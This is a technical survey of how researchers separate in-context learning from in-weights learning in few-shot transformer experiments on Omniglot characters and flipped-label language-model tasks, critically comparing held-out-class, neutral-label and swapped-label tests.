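# Tests that tell in-context learning from in-weights learning in few-shot transformer experiments

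## The few-shot task and its two solutions

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained neural network to carry out a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Given a few worked additions, or a few English words with their French translations, the model could continue the series. Language models also answer a great deal from associations stored in their weights during training, which researchers call in-weights learning (IWL). When a model answers correctly, it is often hard to tell which of the two it used, because few people can check what the training text contained.

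Much of the research on the difference between ICL and IWL therefore uses small networks and artificial data, where the experimenter composes every training sequence. Many of these studies follow a design from Chan, Santoro and colleagues' *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They trained small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) to label handwritten characters. A network could solve the training task by either ICL or IWL, so they had to test it on sequences unlike those it had trained on to find out which it used.

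### The Omniglot task

The characters come from Omniglot, a public dataset by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets (*The Omniglot challenge*, 2019). It has 1,623 classes, one for each character, and 20 drawings of each class, each by a different person. A single drawing is an exemplar of its class.

Chan and colleagues gave each class an integer label that stayed fixed throughout training. Each input sequence has 17 elements. The first 16 form the context, which consists of eight exemplars, each followed by its label. The last element is the query, another exemplar whose label the network must predict. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that prediction only. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

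In a bursty sequence, the query's class and a second class each appear three times in the context, and two other classes appear once each. With letters standing for exemplars, a typical sequence is Y 24, X 23, A 7, X 23, Y 24, Y 24, B 12, X 23, followed by X as the query. The four X's can be four different drawings of the same character. The word "bursty" comes from the study of natural data such as text, where a rare name that has just occurred is likely to occur again soon.

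The second class blocks a shortcut. If only X appeared three times, a network could always be right by giving the most common label in the context, without using the query. Because Y also appears three times, labels 23 and 24 are tied, and this shortcut is right only half the time.

In non-bursty sequences, all the exemplars come at random from the full set of classes. With 1,600 classes in training, the query's class appears among the eight context exemplars in about one sequence in 200, so the context is almost always useless and the network must have learned the label beforehand. Chan and colleagues mixed the two types in various proportions, and in many of their experiments 90% of the sequences were bursty. Later experimenters often trained on bursty sequences alone, as Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) did in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* and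 Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) did in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. A shorter version of the task, handy for examples, has two exemplar-label pairs and a query. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used it in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*.

### Two ways to reach the same answer

Take the short sequence X 23, Y 24, query X, where the query is a new drawing of the character X.

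A network that uses ICL matches the query to an exemplar in the context and outputs that exemplar's label. Here the query matches the first exemplar, so the answer is 23. A network that uses IWL recognises the character and outputs the label it learned for that character in training, without using the context. X had the label 23 throughout training, so the answer is again 23.

Both strategies depend on the weights, because even matching a query to the context is a procedure the network learned. They differ in that ICL takes the pairing between X and 23 from the current sequence, while IWL takes it from earlier ones. Singh and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that the distinction is often less clear than this, because ICL can draw partly on stored information and behaviour that looks like IWL may involve some crude copying from the context. Their later work found a hybrid strategy that takes the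 pairing from the weights but needs the label to be present in the context.

### Attention and induction heads

A transformer turns each element of the sequence into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention moves information between positions, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made it the basis of the whole architecture. At each position, the network computes a search vector *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. (*q* is usually also called a "query", but here that word always means the final exemplar.) The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *d* is the length of the key vectors, and the output at *i* is the weighted sum of the values. The weights at each position add up to one, and in the transformers discussed here a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero. Each layer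 runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The standard network in Chan and colleagues' experiments had 12 layers of eight heads and about 830,000 parameters, far fewer than any current language model has.

Heads in different layers can combine into a circuit that does ICL. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied heads that complete repeated patterns, which they named induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier and A occurs again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next element. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer to supply the information that A came before B, because B itself doesn't contain it.

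On the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the previous-token head copies information about each element into the position after it, so the vector at label 0 also carries information about exemplar A, and the vector at label 1 carries information about B. At the final position, the induction head compares the query with this copied information. The best match is at label 0, so that position gets most of the attention weight, and the head copies 0 to the output. On Omniglot, the match usually has to be approximate because the query and the exemplar in the context may be different drawings of the same character.

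None of this depends on what A is or which label follows it, so an induction circuit can handle a character that never appeared in training, provided the network can tell that two drawings show the same character. IWL cannot do this because it works like an ordinary image classifier, recognizing a character and recalling its label, and the network has no stored label for a new character.

### Why training performance cannot separate them

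Suppose one network relies wholly on ICL and another wholly on IWL, and both give label 23 a probability of 0.99 when the context is X 23, Y 24 and the query is X. Both have a loss of about 0.01, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, not on how the network arrived at it. The same applies to every other bursty sequence, because labels are fixed and the pairing shown in the context is therefore one that the network could also have stored in its weights during training.

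The usual validation set of new examples can't show which solution a network has learned, because new sequences of the same kind contain the same ambiguity. Singh and colleagues count more than 10²⁷ possible bursty sequences with 1,600 classes, while their longest runs, at 50 million steps of 32 sequences, used about 1.6 billion. Practically every training sequence was new to the network, so training accuracy already measured accuracy on unseen sequences.

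Small differences in the loss don't reliably show which strategy a model uses. Singh and colleagues conjectured in the same paper that ICL might leave a slightly higher loss than IWL, because attention spreads some weight over elements that don't match. Even if they are right, a falling loss could equally come from sharper matching or from a change of strategy.

Earlier few-shot research did not have this problem. *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) also used Omniglot, but shuffled the labels for every new sequence, or "episode". A character with label 3 in one episode might have label 1 in the next, so a pairing learned in one episode was no use in another. A network with an external memory, trained on episodes of five classes and tested on characters it had never seen, was right 82.8% of the time on the second showing of a character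 and 98.1% on the tenth. A feed-forward network, which could not retain earlier items, stayed close to 20%, the chance level for five labels. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) also used training episodes. Each contained a small set of classes, a few labelled examples of them, and further images for the network to classify using those examples.

Under this regime, a training curve does carry information about strategy. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) reshuffled labels, with two exemplar-label pairs per sequence and five possible labels. Training accuracy first stuck at about 50%, the score of a network that has learned to pick one of the two labels in the context but not to match the query. It then rose abruptly to 99.99% when the induction heads formed. Because the basic dataset allowed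 only 78,400 different sequences, few enough that a network might memorise them whole, they also checked that the network could handle unseen characters.

Chan and colleagues gave up this clarity on purpose because they wanted to know why ICL arises in language models, which nobody trains on reshuffled labels. Words mostly keep their meanings from one text to the next, so a language model can benefit from both memory and context. A training task with fixed labels and bursty sequences reproduces that situation on a small scale.

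When Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, ICL was the only solution, so accuracy measured ICL. All four architectures they compared came close to 100% accuracy within a million steps. When they kept the labels fixed, they needed a separate test for each strategy.

### What a test does, and what it costs

A test, or probe, is here a set of evaluation sequences on which different strategies give different answers. (In other work on neural networks a probe is usually a classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations, which is another thing entirely.)

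ICL and IWL give the same answer on every bursty training sequence, so a test that separates them must break some regularity of those sequences. The test can change the labels. If the context reads X 0, Y 1 and the query is X, ICL gives 0 and IWL gives 23. The test can also leave the query's class out of the context, so that ICL has nothing to match and only a stored pairing can help. Chan and colleagues used a test of each kind.

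Neither answer to the relabelled sequence is the correct one. Context and memory never conflicted in training, so training did not settle which the network should follow when they do. Chan and colleagues note that the sequences are ambiguous by design and measure the network's bias towards one strategy. "Accuracy" on such a test means agreement with the strategy that the experimenter chose to count as right. A network that can use both strategies but favours memory may therefore get a low score for ICL.

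The other drawback is that the network now faces inputs it was never trained to handle. Training directly constrains the network's answers only on bursty sequences. A poor score may mean that the network lacks the strategy, or only that the strategy fails on unfamiliar inputs. In a 2023 study by Singh and colleagues, the network reached 100% accuracy on training sequences, but its accuracy on sequences without the query's class in the context rose very slowly. They attributed the slow rise to these sequences being outside the training distribution.

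How much an unfamiliar test format lowers a network's score depends on the training data. If some of the training sequences are non-bursty, the network has been trained on many contexts that lack the query's class, so a test of that form is much more familiar. Singh and colleagues used this to explain why networks trained on a mix of bursty and non-bursty sequences scored so much higher on the test in Chan and colleagues' experiments. A difference in score between two networks with the same architecture can therefore reflect how familiar the test format is to each network as well as which strategy it uses.

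Singh and colleagues also reported in that 2023 paper that ICL can emerge and then fade over a long training run while the training loss keeps falling. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical account of this fading. The claim rests on tests that use sequences only ICL can answer. Researchers usually track a network's accuracy on such sequences throughout training, as *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes.

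## Few-shot tests with reassigned labels, on new and on trained classes

The most common way to isolate ICL is to give two classes arbitrary labels, usually 0 and 1, and randomly reassign them for every test sequence. The held-out-class test uses characters absent from training, while the neutral-label test uses training characters without their usual labels. Papers often report both scores as "ICL accuracy", but they can fall for different reasons.

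### Building the sequences

Chan and colleagues took the held-out-class test from standard few-shot research. The experimenter sets some characters aside before training. For each test sequence, a program picks two of them at random, P and Q, and randomly labels one 0 and the other 1. It takes four drawings of each, shuffles all eight and puts the assigned label after each one. The query is another drawing of P or Q. For example, if the sequence is P 1, Q 0, Q 0, P 1, Q 0, P 1, P 1, Q 0 and the query is P, the correct answer is 1. When the same two characters come up again, P may be labeled 0. An answer counts as right if the network's output for the correct label exceeds its output for the other label in the context, so guessing scores 50%.

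Training on 1,600 of Omniglot's 1,623 classes leaves 23 for the test. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) uses that split and adds a harder version of the test. The context still has eight pairs, but they are two drawings of each of four characters, labelled 0 to 3, so a network that picks one of the four labels at random is right only a quarter of the time.

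Kapl and colleagues reserved only ten characters, trained on the other 1,613, and scored every saved version of each network on the same 10,000 test sequences. With that many sequences, a network that guesses will rarely score more than one percentage point from 50%. The choice of characters is a bigger limitation. Ten characters make only 45 pairs, and they used the same ten for every training run. The spread between runs therefore reflects different starting weights and training sequences, but not different test characters. If two of the ten look alike, all the curves are lower. This matters little for comparing architectures, which was their aim, but it makes the height of any single curve less informative.

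For the neutral-label test, the program picks the two classes from the training set instead. If X and Y had the labels 23 and 24 throughout training, the context now shows X with label 0 and Y with label 1, four times each. The correct answer to the query X is then 0. Labels 23 and 24 do not appear in the sequence.

The curves from which Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that ICL fades are most likely neutral-label curves. The test is easy to mistake because they write that they follow Chan and colleagues, whose main test used held-out characters. But they never mention holding characters out, and the example in their appendix relabels X and Y, the same two characters that carry 23 and 24 in their example of a training sequence. They also explain that "these labels were not associated with these exemplars during training", which would be an odd thing to say about characters that never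 appeared in training. In their 2025 paper on the hybrid strategy, Singh and colleagues state explicitly that they replaced the training labels with 0 and 1. The context in that test has only two pairs, so the network gets one example of each class.

### What a high score requires

Take any set of images that could make up a test sequence. Because chance decides the labels, the correct answer is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A rule that uses only the images, including any rule that recalls a stored label, is therefore right half the time. The labels don't help on their own either. Each appears equally often and in random order, so choosing the most common label, the first or the last gets 50% as well. To do better, the network has to combine the query with the pairings in the context. (The hybrid strategy scores 50% too, because the trained label it needs is missing.)

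A high score doesn't show that the network looked for the exemplar most like the query. Some of the networks in *Softmax ≥ Linear* instead attended to the context items least like the query and ruled out those items' labels. With two labels, ruling out 1 means answering 0. Both procedures take the pairing from the context, so it is reasonable to count both as ICL, but a score of 100% is not evidence for an induction head in particular.

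The 50% baseline also depends on having just two labels and scoring only those two. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) used 32 labels, with eight exemplar-label pairs in each context, and counted an answer as right only if it was the correct one of all 32. Guessing among all 32 labels gives about 3% accuracy, but picking at random among eight different labels in the context gives 12.5%, so a network can score four times the chance level by copying alone. The accuracy of Reddy's networks rose slowly while they learned only to choose a label from the context, then jumped to nearly 100% as an induction head formed.

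### Why a low score is ambiguous

When labels are assigned at random, a high score is convincing evidence of in-context learning, but the cause of a low score is unclear. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on average. So does a network that recalls every training label perfectly but ignores the context, because random assignment makes any stored preference right as often as wrong.

A network may score low because it can't match the images. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the image encoder, which turns a drawing into a vector, learned its features from the training characters. If two new characters differ by a small stroke that never mattered in training, the encoder may give them nearly the same vector. The attention heads could then work correctly and still pick the wrong label. This explanation is much weaker for the neutral-label test, because by the end of the longest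 runs in Singh and colleagues' 2023 paper, each of the 1,600 training characters had served as the query about a million times.

Associations learned in training are another possible cause, and they matter more in the neutral-label test. The network has learned to give 23 for X. This doesn't directly lower its score, because the usual scoring compares only the outputs for 0 and 1. But if memorization has displaced the circuit that uses the context, nothing in the network favours 0 over 1. A new character has no label stored in the weights, although one that resembles a training character may still trigger that character's label. The labels 0 and 1 also carry associations from training, where each always went with one particular character, and the test assigns both to something else.

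The network may also have a strategy that works in training but doesn't suit the test format. The test context contains two classes, four times each, whereas a bursty training context typically has four classes in unequal numbers. Networks that Kapl and colleagues trained on the test format scored close to 100%, so the architecture can handle it, but a network trained differently might not.

Intermediate scores are just as hard to interpret. If a network matches correctly in a fraction *m* of the sequences and guesses in the rest, its expected accuracy is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, so a score of 75% means that it matches correctly in half of the sequences. Those sequences could be scattered at random, or they could be the ones whose two characters look very different from each other. Separate scores for each pair of characters would distinguish the two cases.

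### New characters compared with trained ones

Chan and colleagues ran both tests on the same networks. They varied the share of bursty sequences, the number of classes, the number of labels per class and the amount of variation within a class. For each experiment, they repeated the evaluation with training characters relabelled 0 and 1. The curves looked much like those for new characters, with only slightly higher accuracy on the trained ones. They show this gap in graphs but do not give its numerical size.

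That gap combines two opposing effects. Trained characters are easier to recognise, which should raise the score, but they have old labels, which should lower it. A small net advantage suggests that both effects were small, though two large effects that nearly cancel would give the same result.

Chan and colleagues concluded from the comparison that a transformer can learn from the examples in a prompt, at least on this small scale, because the model had no stored examples of the held-out characters to draw on. Some researchers had proposed that language models only draw on examples they saw in training.

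The comparison covers only the first 500,000 training steps. The fading that Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 came in runs up to 100 times as long. That late in training, an old label might reduce accuracy more, and the two curves could separate. Kapl and colleagues trained for 40 million steps, and accuracy on their ten held-out characters rose early and then gradually declined. The decline was smaller in networks that apply the same block of layers several times than in an ordinary 12-layer network. The networks with repeated layers also ended with higher accuracy on new characters and lower accuracy from memory.

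New characters have no stored labels, so a decline on them shows that a decline doesn't require a conflict between a stored label and the one given in context. Singh and colleagues found a decline on what seem to be trained characters, so unfamiliar images aren't required either. But neither paper reports both tests on the same long run, and the size of each effect late in training is still unknown.

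A correct answer also means something different in the two tests. Chan and colleagues say that their ICL test measures a bias, which fits the neutral-label test well because a trained character's old label competes with the one in the context.

The remark applies less well to the held-out-class test, which was their main test. The weights hold no label for P, so the context is the only evidence of its label, and a network that answers wrongly has failed at the task. A low score on new characters is therefore better evidence of a missing ability than a low score on trained characters, which may only reflect a preference for the labels learned in training.

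Averaging the two scores hides this distinction. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a single ICL accuracy, averaged over a test on new classes and a test on trained classes with permuted labels. A network that scores 100% on new classes and 0% on relabelled trained classes gets the same 50% average as a network that scores 50% on both.

### New classes, new labels and new embeddings

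A "new" class in these tests is rarely new in every respect. Its label can be familiar from training, and the embeddings of its items (the vectors that represent them inside the network) can also be familiar to varying degrees.

Making sure that a test class is new takes some care. To get more than 1,623 classes, Chan and colleagues rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with and without mirroring, which gives eight versions of every character. They treated each version as a separate class and trained on 12,800 of them. They made sure that no held-out class was a rotated or mirrored copy of a training class, because the test could otherwise have included characters already in the training set. A plus sign, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn, so its rotated version would be a training class under another label. Even with a less regular shape, the encoder would have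 learned strokes and proportions that carry over to the copy.

In their 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues also trained on 12,800 of the 12,984 versions, but chose them at random. Nearly all of the 184 remaining classes must therefore have a rotated or mirrored copy in the training set, so they would make a poor held-out-class test. This does not affect the paper's results, because its ICL test uses trained classes.

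Symmetric characters also affect training. A plus sign in the training set produces eight classes with different labels but nearly identical images. A network relying on memory alone can label these images correctly only one time in eight, whereas ICL still works because the context shows which label applies. Chan and colleagues warn that this may have pushed the networks with 12,800 classes further towards ICL. Kapl and colleagues used no rotated or mirrored copies, so neither their training set nor their test set has this problem.

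The tests use the labels 0 and 1, which Chan and colleagues point out in an appendix were ordinary training labels. In their experiments with skewed class frequencies, these were the two most common labels. Their networks were not built to handle new labels. Each label has its own output, and training steadily lowers the output of a label that is never correct in training, because the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is the probability the network gives to the label, which is always positive. The vector that represents a new label in the context would also still have its random starting value. For future work, Chan and colleagues suggest either using the same vectors for labels in the input and the output or building new labels from familiar parts, as language models build rare words from word pieces.

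They add that familiar labels make the test harder, if anything, because the network has to overcome the associations it learned for 0 and 1. That is true compared with an ideal new label, which the network could process normally but had never linked to an image. For the networks they trained, though, an unused label would probably have made the test much harder than 0 and 1 did.

Results obtained with only the labels 0 and 1 could reflect some peculiarity of those two labels. Singh and colleagues tried other pairs in 2023, such as 15 and 20, and found little difference, though they give no numbers. This check is most reassuring when all classes are equally common, because 0 and 1 are then just two labels among 1,600. They are not interchangeable with the other labels when class frequencies are skewed. In one of Chan and colleagues' settings, the frequency of a class is proportional to 1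 divided by its rank, so the most common class appears twice as often as the next and 16 times as often as the sixteenth. A network could then lean towards 0 for reasons unrelated to the context.

Embeddings are harder to classify as new or old. A new Omniglot character always produces new embeddings, but they come from an encoder that has adapted to the training characters. In some of their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues removed this adaptation by using an encoder trained on photographs and then frozen.

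Reddy used vectors instead of images. Each item has 63 components, plus some others that give its position. A class has a randomly drawn centre *μ*, and an exemplar of the class is (*μ* + *εη*)/√(1 + *ε*²), where *η* is random noise and *ε* is usually 0.1. For the test, Reddy drew new centres from the same distribution and assigned them existing labels at random. The dot product of two exemplars from the same class is about 1/(1 + *ε*²), or 0.99. For exemplars of different classes, it averages zero and typically deviates by about 1/√63, or 0.13. These figures are the same for new and trained classes, so the new classes are just as easy to tell apart, and a low score is much less likely to be due to unfamiliar items. *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (2026) describes a similar test, with new class centres, the old set of labels and one exemplar of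 each new class in the context.

Each word's embedding in a language model is a row in a trained table, so an item the model has never been trained on needs an artificial vector. Some tests insert random vectors for this purpose.

| Study | Classes in the test | Labels in the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | Held-out characters; trained characters in an appendix | 0 and 1 |
| *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* | 23 held-out characters | 0 and 1, or 0 to 3 |
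| Kapl and colleagues | 10 held-out characters | 0 and 1 |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Trained characters, judging by their example | 0 and 1; other pairs as a check |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Trained characters | 0 and 1 |
| Reddy | New random vectors | Any of the 32 training labels |
| *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* | New random vectors | The training labels |

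### New labellings of familiar points

In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, the items are points on a sphere, and only their labelling can be new. To make a context, a program draws class vectors at random on the sphere (five in most experiments) and gives every point the label of the nearest class vector. The network receives a set of labelled points, but not the class vectors, and has to label one more point.

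In the main experiments, every context has its own class vectors. A run of 200,000 batches with 2,048 contexts each produces about 410 million different labellings of the sphere, far too many to memorise. A network with a single layer of softmax attention learned to take something close to a weighted vote. The score for label *c* at the query point *q* is

*s*(*c*) = *a* · Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over the context points with label *c*,

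where *w*ᵢ = exp(*b* *x*ᵢ·*q*) / Σⱼ exp(*b* *x*ⱼ·*q*).

Here *x*ᵢ is a point in the context, and *a* and *b* are constants the network learns. Points nearer the query get more weight, and a larger *b* concentrates the weight on the nearest points.

One step of gradient descent leads to the same formula. The classifier starts by giving each of *C* labels the probability 1/*C* everywhere. For a single labelled example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a label's score is 1/*C* − 1 if the label is correct and 1/*C* if it is not. The step changes the scores at the query in proportion to a kernel *k*(*x*ᵢ, *q*), which measures how close the example is to the query. After a step of size *η* over *n* examples, the score of label *c* is (*η*/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *q*), summed over the examples with that label, minus a term that is the same for all labels and so does not affect the probabilities.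 With a Gaussian kernel on a sphere, *k*(*x*ᵢ, *q*) is proportional to exp(*b* *x*ᵢ·*q*). Attention also divides by the sum of the weights, which amounts to a step size that varies with the context. The paper calls this kernel gradient descent with a context-adaptive learning rate.

To test whether this ability fades, the researchers trained the network on only a fixed number *m* of sets of class vectors. Each context had 30 points on a sphere in three dimensions, six for each of five labels. They also added a multi-layer perceptron (a block of ordinary neural-network layers) after the attention layer to make memorising possible. With two sets, the network seemed to memorise them straight away and did badly on new class vectors. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, accuracy on new class vectors rose and later fell. With 512 or 2,048 sets, that accuracy was more persistent.

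For *m* = 16, they compared two tests over the same run, one with fresh class vectors in every context and the other with the 16 sets from training. Accuracy on fresh class vectors peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the trained sets kept rising. At the peak, the weights resembled those that carry out the weighted vote, with some noise, but by the end of training they no longer did.

The test on trained sets keeps the labellings that the network learned, so it is not a neutral-label test. The network can answer from either context or memory, as in training. Accuracy on this control kept rising, so a general breakdown of the network can't explain the fall in accuracy on fresh class vectors. Unfamiliar items can't explain the fall either, because points from all over the sphere occur in training under each of the 16 sets, and fresh class vectors change only how the sphere is divided into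 labelled regions.

Memory has to work differently here than it does with characters, because the same point may have label 2 under one set and label 5 under another. A network that has memorised the 16 sets still needs the context to tell which one applies. The fall on fresh class vectors therefore probably reflects a change in how the network uses the context, from working out any labelling to selecting a stored one. The final weights are hard to interpret, so they do not confirm this directly.

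*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* proposes a reason why success on fresh tasks comes first. Its theory breaks the function that memorises the training tasks into terms of increasing degree. The low-degree terms alone approximate the function that would solve every task of the same kind. A network that has fitted only those terms therefore does well on fresh tasks, but it loses some of that accuracy as it fits the higher-degree terms.

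On this account, a network can score well on new tasks because its memorising is incomplete, even if it never learned a separate procedure for using context. The theory also predicts that the network will typically fall short of the general solution even at its best. The run with 16 sets is inconclusive. Its weights at the peak were close to the weighted vote, which suggests a real procedure for learning from context. But they were also noisy, which the researchers attributed to memorising that had already begun, and a half-finished memorising solution might have similar weights.

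## Swapped-label tests that set the context against memory

In the neutral-label test, a trained character's old label is missing from the context and doesn't count in the scoring. A network that relies on memory therefore scores 50%, the same as one that has learned nothing. The swapped-label test distinguishes them by making the old label one of the two possible answers.

### One sequence, two answers

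Singh and colleagues described the swapped-label test in an appendix to their 2023 paper, as a stricter check on ICL. If characters X and Y had the labels 23 and 24 in training, the test swaps them. The context shows four drawings of X labelled 24 and four of Y labelled 23, in mixed order, followed by X as the query. A network answers 24 if it uses the pairing in the context and 23 if it uses the pairing stored in its weights. Both characters and both labels appeared in training, so unfamiliar items are unlikely to explain a low score.

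The score is the share of sequences on which the network gives the context's label. Singh and colleagues take a score of 1 to mean ICL and a score of 0 to mean IWL. But a score of 0 shows IWL only if the network nearly always answers with one of the two labels in the context. If the network chooses among all 1,600 labels, one that picks at random will also score close to 0, although it has memorised nothing. Singh and colleagues don't specify which outputs they compared. Counting the 24s and the 23s separately would remove the doubt.

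### What a score of one half can mean

A score of 0.5 can come from very different networks. In one, context and memory influence the answer about equally on every sequence, and small differences between drawings decide it. Another might consistently use the context for some characters and memory for others. This is likely when some classes are much more common than others, because a network can then memorise the common characters and use the context for the rare ones. A third may have learned only to pick one of the two labels in the context.

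The loss helps to distinguish these cases. We can compute it as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the context's label. A network that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every sequence. If it instead gives the context's label 0.99 on half the sequences and 0.01 on the other half, the average loss is (0.01 + 4.61)/2, or 2.31, though the accuracy is still 50%. A network that weighs context and memory equally has the same 0.69 loss as one that guesses, but the neutral-label test can separate them. The old labels are not options in that test, so the balanced network should do well and the guessing one should stay at 50%.

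Scores between 0 and 0.5 are ambiguous in the same way. Singh and colleagues found that networks trained on 1,600 classes never reached 0.5, while those trained on 12,800 classes rose above it before declining. Singh and colleagues suggest that the networks with 1,600 classes may have overridden their memory on some sequences. But a context signal slightly weaker than memory on every sequence could produce the same score.

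### Flipped labels in language models

Singh and colleagues borrowed the idea from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023). In that study, a prompt contained 16 examples of each class, such as positive and negative film reviews, with some or all of the labels flipped. The model then had to label a new review. Memory, in this test, was what the model had learned about the words "positive" and "negative" in training.

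Wei and colleagues measured accuracy against the true labels, so a model that follows flipped examples perfectly scores 0%. The OpenAI model text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct examples and 22.5% when every label was flipped. The GPT-3 models, which have up to 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions (models trained further on tasks phrased as instructions) did not fall below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what a model learned in training emerges as models get larger.

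Swapped-label tests on language models are only loosely comparable to those on Omniglot. A language model can already tell a good review from a bad one, so it may only need to reverse its usual answer. A small transformer can't do this on Omniglot, because the test gives a character the label of another character.

In later studies, larger models also tended to follow flipped labels more, but smaller models could follow them too. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested LLaMa and Falcon models with every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Accuracy on flipped labels rose well above guessing, including in models with 7 billion parameters. However, the models stayed less certain than with normal labels. For film reviews, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was higher by 0.52 in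 the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 and by 0.17 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The curves had levelled off, so more examples seemed unlikely to close the gap. An instruction saying that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once the prompt held many examples.

Kossen and colleagues therefore reject both halves of the earlier claim, concluding that small models do respond to flipped labels and that large ones do not fully override their training. Part of the disagreement is over whether to measure accuracy or entropy. Accuracy depends on which label the model ranks first, while entropy reflects how far ahead that label is. A model can follow the flipped examples on every query and still be less certain than usual.

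*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even smaller models, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters and built wholly or partly without attention, learned flipped labels on tasks that test understanding of a given text.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion after testing eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and since the two always differ, it would be zero for any model.

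The paper also gives more useful figures for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the true labels on 90.4% of the sentences. With eight flipped examples, it followed the flipped labels on 52.6%. One flipped example lowered its accuracy on film reviews by 5 to 10 percentage points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was still growing at the largest number tested. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for two classes. The model might follow the flipped labels more often if given more examples, so the 52.6% does not show that it is unable to follow them.

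Krishna Kumar also gives separate figures for the true and the flipped label, which matters when there are more than two labels. On a three-label task, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, 58.9% of the answers matched the true label and 27.0% matched the flipped one. The remaining 14.1% matched neither, so not every failure to follow the context should be attributed to memory.

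Training, as well as scale, affects how well a model follows flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training in which arbitrary symbols replace the usual labels. This training included no flipped labels, but it restored much of the ability to follow them that instruction tuning had weakened. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses a task in which the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, models that were only prompted did badly, and fine-tuned models did much better.

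Following flipped labels isn't always desirable. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) treats flipped labels as noise and finds that larger models are more easily affected by noise. The same result can count as flexibility or as susceptibility to bad examples.

### Swapped labels beside new classes

Besides accuracy on new classes, Reddy measured in-context learning by changing the labels of classes the model had seen in training. The changed labels in the context conflict with any the model has memorized, a conflict that can't arise with new classes because the model has no memorized labels for them.

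Reddy plots the second measure for one setting, with 512 classes, but does not discuss it in the results. ICL did not fade in Reddy's simulations, so the simulations cannot show whether the two measures would have fallen together.

In this version, each class's label must differ from its training label, but two classes need not exchange labels. At most eight of the 32 labels appear in a context, so the query's old label may be missing, whereas a true swap always includes it. Memory alone still gives the old label when it is missing, but the hybrid strategy cannot, because it needs the label to be in the context.

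### A graded score with two targets

Accuracy is the same whether a network gives the context's label a slightly higher probability than any other label or a probability near 1. Instead of accuracy, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, measured how close a network's output came to each of two conflicting targets.

Ku and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks. In the Omniglot task, each of the 1,623 characters has the label 0 or 1, and a prompt shows two labelled characters, one of them from the query's class. In the sinusoid task, the prompt gives ten points on a curve *A* sin(*x* + *φ*), and the network predicts the height of the curve at another point. They varied two properties of training, stability and reliability. Stability is how slowly the labels, or the curve, change from one training step to the next.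 Reliability is how accurate the examples in the prompt are.

For the test, they drew a second task independently of the current training task and used it to label the examples in the prompt. Each query then has two targets: the answer under the second task, which a network can get only from the prompt, and the answer under the training task, which it can get from its weights. If *E*_ICL and *E*_IWL are the network's errors relative to these targets, the preference score is

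*S* = *E*_IWL / (*E*_ICL + *E*_IWL).

A score of 1 means that the network relies only on the context, and 0 means that it relies only on its weights. For characters, the error is −log *p* for the target label. If the targets conflict and the network gives the context's label a probability of 0.9 and the weight-based label 0.1, *E*_ICL is 0.105 and *E*_IWL is 2.30, so *S* is 0.96. For curves, the error is the squared distance. A prediction three quarters of the way from the weight-based target to the context-based one scores 0.75²/(0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.9. The score exaggerates the influence of the stronger strategy, so 0.9 does not mean that the context contributes 90% of the answer.

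#### What stability and reliability did

After 50,000 training steps, networks on the sinusoid task relied less on the context when the training task was more stable. When the curve never changed, they relied almost entirely on their weights. On Omniglot, the reliability of the examples mattered most until the labels were very stable, and then the preference for the context dropped sharply. One paragraph heading in the paper reads "Stable environments favor ICL", but the text beneath it and the figure both show that stability favours in-weights learning, and Ku and colleagues correct the heading in their conference slides.

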